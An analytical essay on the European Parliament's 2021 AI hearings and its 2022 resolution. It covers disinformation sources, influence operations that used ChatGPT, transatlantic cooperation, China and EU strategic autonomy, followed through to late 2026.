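Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of political communication at Oxford, warned against exaggerating the threat. According to the working paper, the Reuters Institute found that news made up 15% of Americans' daily media consumption and that "only 0.15 percent comprised fake news". Readers could easily mistake the second figure for a share of news.

Nielsen's published notes, *Building resilience to disinformation (both foreign and domestic)* (2021), are clearer. The figure is a share of everything Americans watch and read, and it comes from another team's study, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020). The study used a nationally representative sample of television, desktop and mobile use. News of any sort took up at most 14.2% of people's media time, so fake news was equivalent to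 about 1% of news. For someone who spends eight hours a day on media, that is up to 68 minutes of news and 43 seconds of fake news.

However, an average can hide large differences between users. Nielsen also cited a study of Twitter in which fake news made up nearly 6% of news consumption, but 1% of users saw 80% of the fake news. Time is a crude measure of influence too, because a false claim that takes ten seconds to read could matter a great deal just before a vote.

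The bigger limitation is the definition of fake news, which Allen and colleagues took to mean false or misleading information that poses as legitimate news. That would not normally include a politician's false statement in an ordinary television bulletin. The researchers suspected that ordinary news, or people's avoidance of news, did more to misinform the public than fake news did. One of them, David Rothschild, told Inverse that anyone worried about misinformation should look at untruths in the mainstream. The 0.15% figure is good evidence that fake news sites have a small audience, but it does not show that people rarely encounter political falsehoods, and Nielsen did not claim that it did.

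### Foreign attack or domestic source?

INGE's chair, the French social democrat Raphaël Glucksmann, wanted new rules against disinformation campaigns that foreign actors produce "on an industrial scale". Alex Stamos, who ran the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the same panel that many democracies still saw the problem as it had looked in 2016, when Russia interfered in the US presidential election. Researchers in his group attributed the vast majority of online disinformation and political interference to domestic actors. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of misinformation researchers, also found that the most active spreaders were domestic figures with large followings, and that traditional media then picked up their claims.

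Stamos also explained how foreign and domestic actors can work together. A foreign operator introduces an idea into a country's political debate, and domestic politicians repeat it, which hides its origin. Alternatively, the operator hires local people, whose knowledge of the country makes their material more believable. Such cases support both Glucksmann's point about where claims start and Stamos's point about who gives them an audience.

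The distinction still matters for policy because a government can sanction a foreign agency or expel its staff, but can do much less about a member of parliament who repeats the same claim. Few democrats would want it to do more, since most disinformation is legal speech. Glucksmann wanted to preserve free speech and democratic debate within the EU.

Nielsen cited the Reuters Institute's survey of online news users, in which 38% of respondents across 20 EU countries named their own government, politicians or parties as the source of false information that worried them most. Another 12% named journalists or news organisations, and 11% named foreign governments. The working paper calls the 38% a majority, but Nielsen called those who worried more about domestic politicians or media "a large plurality". Press Gazette reported similar figures across all 40 markets in the survey, with 40% naming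 domestic politicians and 10% naming foreign governments.

The survey measures people's worries, which partly vary with their politics. The Reuters Institute's *Executive Summary and Key Findings of the 2020 Report* (2020) notes that in some countries, including the United States, people on the right are more likely to blame the media. The answers date from January 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nielsen nevertheless told members that research largely supports the public's view, and apologised in case this was "inconvenient and even rude".

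Nielsen's policy argument holds even if the public is partly wrong. Foreign operations often aim to weaken trust in institutions, and politicians who exaggerate the power of these operations further that aim. If a government acts only against foreign sources, voters who distrust their own politicians may see this as censorship by an elite protecting itself. Nielsen wanted the EU to support independent news media, fact-checkers, researchers and media education instead. In 2018, a Commission expert group had recommended spending at least €100 million on this, less than 0.1% of the EU's annual budget, but the EU had not provided the money.

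Stamos's evidence came mainly from the United States, where a sitting president had disputed an election result, and it may not apply well to a small European country with a hostile neighbour. But neither the working paper nor the press release contains comparable evidence that most disinformation in Europe came from abroad.

Parliament's press office softened the finding that domestic actors are the main source of the problem. It wrote instead that domestic actors and local proxies may amplify foreign interference. The political groups mostly avoid the issue in their statements in the working paper.

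| Group | Main concerns | Foreign or domestic disinformation? |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | Hate speech, disinformation, bias and manipulation of choices | Takes no position |
| S&D | Fundamental rights, misleading content and AI in democratic processes | Takes no position |
| Renew Europe | Mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulation of elections | Names authoritarian regimes only as users of surveillance |
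| ID (nationalist right) | Disinformation as a tool of foreign governments | Puts the foreign threat first |
| Greens/EFA | Surveillance and the business model of big platforms | Takes no position |
| The Left | Power of large technology companies and biometric surveillance | Takes no position |

Only ID responded to Nielsen's evidence. It accepted that the public pays more attention to domestic politicians and media, but argued that "we have to focus more" on external actors because they aim at the roots of democracy. This argument about motive does not answer Stamos's point about scale. According to the European Parliament's minutes, *AIDA-INGE-utskottens offentliga utfrågning* (2021), the conservative ECR group submitted no statement, although its members spoke on both panels.

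### From the working paper to the resolution

The 2022 resolution's paragraphs on democracy follow the working paper closely enough to show what the resolution's drafters used. In paragraph 90, the European Parliament warns that dominant platforms use AI to learn more about a person's identity, behaviour and "decisional history", an unusual phrase that also appears in the working paper's passage on Raskin. The paragraph omits the working paper's comparison with doctors and lawyers and its suggestion that platforms should owe their users a similar duty.

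Paragraph 92 describes the conflict between removing divisive language and a business model that depends on engagement, in nearly the same words as the passage on Theocharis. It also requires strong evidence for AI-powered solutions before anyone uses them, a condition that comes from the S&D statement. According to the paragraph, AI had so far performed poorly at understanding context. Language models have since become much better at this, but someone still has to define abuse for them.

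Paragraph 89, on authoritarian regimes that monitor and rank their citizens, resembles Renew's statement and covers the first part of Tudorache's programme. Paragraphs 85 to 88 are more general. They call for caution because lawmakers struggle to keep up with AI, but also for a careful analysis of necessity and proportionality so that rules do not hamper innovation.

The finding on domestic actors is missing from these paragraphs, and from paragraphs 54 and 55 in the section on security. Paragraph 54 treats bots, fake accounts and election manipulation as means of hybrid warfare and foreign interference. Paragraph 91 describes platforms as possible tools of foreign interference, "acting as networks for propaganda, trolling and harassment". In his notes, Nielsen had used very similar terms for a different problem, "networked propaganda" by political actors and partisan media, alongside harassment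 and trolling that often target women and minorities. If the drafters took the phrase from the summary of his testimony, they presented a largely domestic problem as foreign interference.

There was already some evidence for the warning in paragraph 55 that deepfakes create doubt about all digital content. Ajder and colleagues describe how Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo after months of speculation about his health. Critics called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing his odd appearance in the video. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, but the suspicion of a deepfake had added to a political crisis.

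### The 2021 claims in late 2026

Generative AI has since made convincing text, images and video cheap to produce, so Bulakh was right about the trend. Recent cases give less support to Tudorache's claim that AI-powered attacks could be more devastating than conventional ones. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI released *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts it had banned.

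The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work rather than AI output. The campaign mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it appeared to target domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

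The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found that stories in established media appeared to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. A Russian campaign that OpenAI had banned earlier also imitated research with a fake index of countries' "sovereignty", according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026).

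These cases fit Stamos's account well. The operators relied on local proxies and real news outlets, and AI made a familiar kind of propaganda cheaper to run. The operatives also told their superiors that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one false story, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The cases cannot show how much disinformation is foreign, because OpenAI sees only how people use its own products and these investigations concerned covert foreign operations. They would not include a domestic party that uses a chatbot to write a misleading leaflet under its own name.

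EU law has moved towards rules that apply wherever the content comes from. At first the Commission relied heavily on a voluntary code for platforms, and its guidance of May 2021 asked signatories to act against deepfakes, according to IEU Monitoring. The Digital Services Act of 2022 made some duties binding. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommendation systems, pose to elections and public debate. This responds to Kornbluh's complaint about late removal, because platforms have to consider how they spread content before a particular story goes viral. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. Bulakh proposed something similar, which has the same weakness against people who ignore the rules.

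Parliament's own inquiries have remained focused on foreign powers but have paid more attention to their domestic helpers over time. INGE's conclusions, summarised in the European Parliament's *EU must prepare better to fight off foreign interference and disinformation*, concentrate on malicious foreign actors. The European Parliament (2022) added interference by actors based in the EU to the mandate of INGE's successor. In a later resolution, the European Parliament (2024) accused Hungary's Fidesz, then the governing party, of spreading pro-Kremlin propaganda and criticised politicians in mainstream parties for promoting Russian influence. Even that resolution discusses domestic politicians only as spreaders of foreign messages and leaves out falsehoods they invent themselves.

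The latest inquiry is the Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield, named after the Commission's programme for protecting democracy. By June 2026 it had adopted its report by 20 votes to 9, with two abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*. The report names Russia as the primary external threat, lists Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea as also active, and supports a new European centre for democratic resilience. Before launching the programme, the Commission had described the threat more broadly, speaking to the Dutch broadcaster NOS of elections free from interference "whether foreign or domestic". By Nielsen's argument, public trust in the new centre will depend on whether it takes domestic interference seriously, including when the false claims come from a governing party.

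## From the hearings to the 2022 resolution: the United States, China and strategic autonomy

Eight days after the hearing on democracy, AIDA met Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States to discuss quantum computers, which may become far faster than ordinary computers for some calculations. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021) lists five experts. Only one of them, Martin Jetter, head of IBM Europe, came from an American organisation. The attendance list includes no members of Congress or US officials.

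Another speaker was the founder of Pasqal, a French start-up that builds a quantum computer that competes with IBM's. Europeans could work with IBM and probably get the technology sooner, or back Pasqal and have a supplier of their own. Over the following year, Parliament faced the same choice about AI and decided to do both.

### Franke's case for AI diplomacy

AIDA had asked Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, for a study of AI and foreign policy. In *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, Franke (2021) argued that Europeans treated AI as a matter of economics and regulation and largely ignored its effect on the balance of power. Economy or innovation ministries had led the work on almost all of the 21 national AI strategies that EU members had published by then. Only a few of the strategies discussed military uses, and only France had a separate military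 AI strategy.

In Franke's view the EU could not stay out of power politics by concentrating on rules. Breaking up an American technology company, or excluding a Chinese supplier from telecoms networks, affects the rivalry between the two countries, whatever the EU intends. The study describes six ways in which AI could change the EU's position:

- **US-China competition.** Europe might have to choose between two spheres of influence, while the rivals rush immature systems into use.
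- **Authoritarian control.** Surveillance could help governments enrich their citizens without giving up control over them, and other states could import the model.
- **AI nationalism.** Governments might block foreign takeovers and research partnerships, or even nationalise important companies.
- **Private power.** States depend on companies that can refuse them, as Apple did when the US government wanted access to a terrorist's iPhone.
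- **Military power.** AI could change the relative strength of armed forces and make it harder for allies to operate together.
- **Artificial general intelligence.** A state might attack first if it believed a rival was close to building a system with human-level abilities across many tasks.

These are mechanisms without estimated probabilities, and several were already visible in 2021. Franke still described general AI as science fiction, which quickly became dated. The warning about a first strike did not depend on general AI, because a false rumour could be enough to trigger one.

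Franke recommended working closely with the United States and rejected keeping an equal distance from Washington and Beijing. But Franke also advised against presenting transatlantic cooperation on AI as a campaign against China, because Europeans felt less urgency about countering China. Research on privacy and military logistics would be easier to start with. Franke also wanted more European research, because American analysts naturally focused on American concerns. The NSCAI's final report, for example, mentioned China 699 times and Russia 64 times, although Russia is a greater concern in countries such as Poland.

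Another study for Parliament, *Europe's Digital Decade and Autonomy*, followed in October. AIDA cited it in the final report, though Voss had not listed it in his draft.

### Washington, then the national parliaments

Six AIDA members travelled to Washington from 1 to 4 November. Tudorache told Agence Europe that they had promoted "human-centric" regulation and looked for areas where the two sides' rules might converge. According to Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021), he described common AI standards after the trip as a central part of the TTC's work but acknowledged that the two sides set standards differently.

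American and EU standards differ legally as well as technically. American standards are mostly voluntary and industry-led. In the EU, the Commission can ask standards bodies to write specifications for a law, and products that meet them are presumed to comply with that law. A document that serves as advice in the United States could therefore be a practical route to market in the EU.

The delegation also wanted legislators to have a role in the TTC, which officials and ministers ran. The clearest trace of the visit in the final text is paragraph 265, which asks for an "interparliamentary dimension" involving the European Parliament and Congress. The international passages of Voss's draft did not include this request.

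On 8 November AIDA met members of national parliaments. The programme, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Decade* (2021), scheduled a two-hour panel on AI and the EU's digital plans. National legislators mattered to the autonomy argument because member states make the final decision on foreign takeovers. By Franke's count, ten member states still had no mechanism for screening foreign investment. Voss presented his draft to the committee the next day.

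### Alliance and autonomy in one text

The resolution's foreign policy starts from cooperation with other democracies. In paragraph 46, the European Parliament supports a global agreement on responsible AI but places particular hope in like-minded democracies, which could agree on norms and technical standards and promote them through the UN and the OECD. Paragraph 48 welcomes the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) as a possible forum for setting global rules. Paragraph 266 proposes a transatlantic working group on AI that includes governments, standards bodies, companies and civil society, and a longer-term platform that other partners could join. Tudorache's idea of an alliance of digital democracies and Louie's proposed coalition had taken a similar approach.

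The industrial chapter is about autonomy. Parliament asked the Commission to stress-test supply chains and map dependencies, identify the high-risk ones, and then write a ten-year AI industry strategy with yearly updates. It also wanted governments to treat AI as a critical sector when screening foreign investment. Parliament welcomed European work on processors and supercomputers and the proposed Chips Act, a law to support semiconductor production. It warned that undirected spending could leave the EU with stranded investments (paragraph 258) and called AI a crucial component of technological sovereignty (paragraph 290).

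Paragraph 265 connects the two aims by proposing that allies remedy "strategic vulnerabilities" by building on each other's assets and pooling resources where both sides benefit. This is the looser view of autonomy, which relies on suppliers in friendly countries. It works only while those countries keep selling without using their position to extract concessions. The resolution's international paragraphs include no plan for a dispute with the United States.

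### Where the two aims conflict

Much of the dependence that Parliament wanted to reduce was on the United States. Paragraph 5 describes a small number of technology platforms, most of them American, that attract the best ideas, talent and companies and will probably extend their dominance into AI. Only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU.

A European start-up that reads medical scans might rent American cloud computing, need money to grow and receive a takeover offer from an American company. Under the alliance argument, the sale is ordinary business between partners, and paragraph 106 accepts that founders may legitimately aim to sell, but under the autonomy argument it is another loss of a critical technology. Screening could stop the sale on security grounds, but it would not give the founders another investor.

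Standards raise a similar problem. Parliament asked for common transatlantic standards in paragraph 266, but in paragraph 124 it wanted the EU to "prioritise developing its own standards" and treat international ones as a useful reference. Franke identified a related conflict over ethics. Europeans should want Americans to adopt trustworthy AI if it is a goal for humanity, but American adoption removes the advantage if it is a selling point for products made in Europe.

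The EU and the United States could agree on how to measure a face-recognition system's error rates for different groups of people, even if the EU restricted its use and the United States left the decision to buyers. Computing power is harder to agree on, because chip factories and data centres need huge investment and many customers, and reserving contracts for European suppliers excludes American ones.

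### The case against China

Parliament said that China had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and that it used AI partnerships to export surveillance, social scoring and censorship. Parliament also said that China had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had a strategy for international standards bodies.

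Franke supports the second claim with examples. Chinese suppliers had provided facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Malaysia, and Ethiopian security services had used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor activists. Human Rights Watch had documented mass collection of biometric data from Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so the worry about what China might export was well founded.

The count of 52 agreements is weaker evidence than it looks, because Parliament did not say how many of them covered AI or how many governments had applied them. An agreement on railway equipment, for example, is little evidence about surveillance. Parliament did write that "several" of the standards conflicted with human rights and EU values. Franke also noted that some Chinese surveillance methods do not need AI, and that social credit scoring was an idea that parts of China had tested.

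No speaker listed for the March or April hearings came from a Chinese institution, and members heard about China mainly from its rivals and critics. A Chinese official would presumably have defended government policy, but a Chinese researcher could have explained which systems existed and which were only planned. Voss's draft did usefully complicate the picture by noting that EU companies had sold authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU.

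EU governments had trouble agreeing on a policy. Franke describes a simulated EU-China technology summit in November 2020 that collapsed without a final statement, partly because the players representing Europe could not agree on common positions. Poorer member states had more reason to want Chinese investment in their digital infrastructure.

### The investment gap

The investment gap was the most alarming part of the comparison. Parliament put annual equity investment in AI and blockchain at €25 billion, with more than 80% going to the United States and China and 7%, or €1.75 billion, to the EU. A separate set of figures covers venture capital and private equity in 2019, and a third covers public spending.

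| Measure in the resolution | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital and private equity, 2019 | €2.8 billion | €12.6 billion | €4.9 billion |
| Annual public investment, estimates | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |

These figures can't be added together because their definitions and years differ. Paragraph 112 also gives €7.9 to €9 billion for EU investment in AI in 2019, which must include far more than the public spending in the table. There was a gap on every measure, but its size depended heavily on what the researchers counted.

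All of these sums now look small. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. In November 2026 Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press. The EU's main response, the InvestAI initiative of February 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion over several years, mostly from private sources. The United States has widened its lead over both China and Europe in private investment, although these figures exclude much of the Chinese state's spending.

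### A race, and the hope of exporting rules

Voss wrote in his draft that the "global tech race" had become a fight for survival for the EU. Many researchers had already objected to such language. Countries can benefit from each other's advances in AI, as when a hospital in Lille uses a model trained in California. Talk of a race can also do harm, because a government that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to deploy systems before testing them properly.

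Franke took these objections seriously but thought that even if the EU refused to join the rhetoric, it still had to plan for Washington and Beijing believing it. This seems right, and it is also a reply to Voss. A country that falls behind can lose companies, tax revenue and influence over standards without its survival being at risk.

Another dispute concerned the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad that de Peyron had counted on in March. Voss wrote that the Commission hoped AI rules would repeat the success of EU data protection law. Franke complained that policymakers often treated the effect as automatic. In the final text, Parliament kept the hope of a first-mover advantage but removed the phrase "Brussels effect" and added that the EU's approach required coordinating regulation with international partners.

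Events have supported the more cautious version. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places special duties on higher-risk systems, like the European model. But the US federal government moved the other way when President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

### From Voss's draft to the final vote

A fair comparison should use both versions of the draft. Voss had to leave many recommendations out of the official version because of length limits, so he posted the complete text on his website and promised to table the missing paragraphs as amendments on 6 December. The complete text (European Parliament, 2021) is 55 pages long and has far more on foreign policy, including the TTC and the transatlantic working group.

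| Subject | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Final text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure | EU becomes a "digital colony" of China, the US and others | EU has to follow rules and standards set by others |
| Global agreement on AI | Unlikely, because the stakes are too high for powerful states | EU is pushing for one |
| China and standards | A "standard offensive", with Chinese nationals leading three standards bodies | "Standards activism"; no mention of who leads the bodies |
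| Dependence | Reduce reliance on foreign hardware, software and services | Reinforce open strategic autonomy and identify high-risk dependencies |
| Investment and technology transfer | More scrutiny, especially of partnerships with Chinese firms (complete draft) | Stronger enforcement, with no country named |
| American takeovers | US firms bought 130 AI companies in 2020 | No total given; a sale can be a founder's legitimate aim |

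Most of the changes made the text less dramatic, and some made it more accurate. The nationality of a standards body's president does not show that a government controls its decisions. Voss had also put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at €11 billion, which the final text corrects to €11 trillion. France's AI strategy had already made the colony comparison, describing France and Europe as "cybercolonies" in many respects.

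The complete draft included Franke's main institutional proposal, a European Security Commission on AI, with members from governments, companies and civil society, to study AI's effects on European security and recommend responses. Paragraph 285 of the final text keeps the study and recommendations but drops the commission and doesn't assign the work to anyone else.

The complete draft also called AI a component of strategic autonomy and warned that European forces without AI would struggle to operate alongside American ones. For Voss, then, autonomy in defence partly meant being a capable ally. The final text replaces "strategic autonomy" with "technological sovereignty" without giving reasons, so the relationship between autonomy and alliance is less clear than in his draft.

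AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the AI Standards Hub's *AIDA final report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022). The European Parliament reports that the plenary adopted it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The milder language probably helped win this support, but members were voting on about 300 paragraphs at once, so the result doesn't show how many agreed with those on China or the United States.

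### What became of the alliance

The TTC did some of what AIDA had hoped. In December 2022 it produced a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. In 2023 it produced a shared list of 65 AI terms, which is useful to people who write standards but is not binding. Ministers held their sixth meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the forum has been dormant since Trump returned to office.

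MEPs who visited Washington in February 2025 got a much cooler reception than AIDA's members had in 2021. That month Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris, and Trump threatened tariffs over digital taxes and rules that affected American companies. The Commission nevertheless fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April for breaking the Digital Markets Act. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

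The EU meanwhile pursued several of the autonomy measures from the 2022 resolution. The Commission's AI plan of April 2025 included up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each. In December 2025 negotiators agreed on rules requiring every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive areas, including AI. These rules address the gap Franke had pointed out. In January 2026 Parliament adopted another resolution on technological sovereignty, and the Commission proposed new powers to restrict high-risk technology suppliers.

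Chips show how little room the EU has for strategic autonomy. When Franke wrote, the EU's share of the world chip market had been about 10% for three decades. The Chips Act set a goal of 20% by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. The gigafactories may therefore lead Europeans to buy more from the United States, the supplier they wanted to depend on less.

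The hoped-for coalition has also become smaller. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported. Neither the United States nor China signed. American companies joined a European-led initiative without their government, which AIDA's plan for cooperation between governments and parliaments had not provided for.
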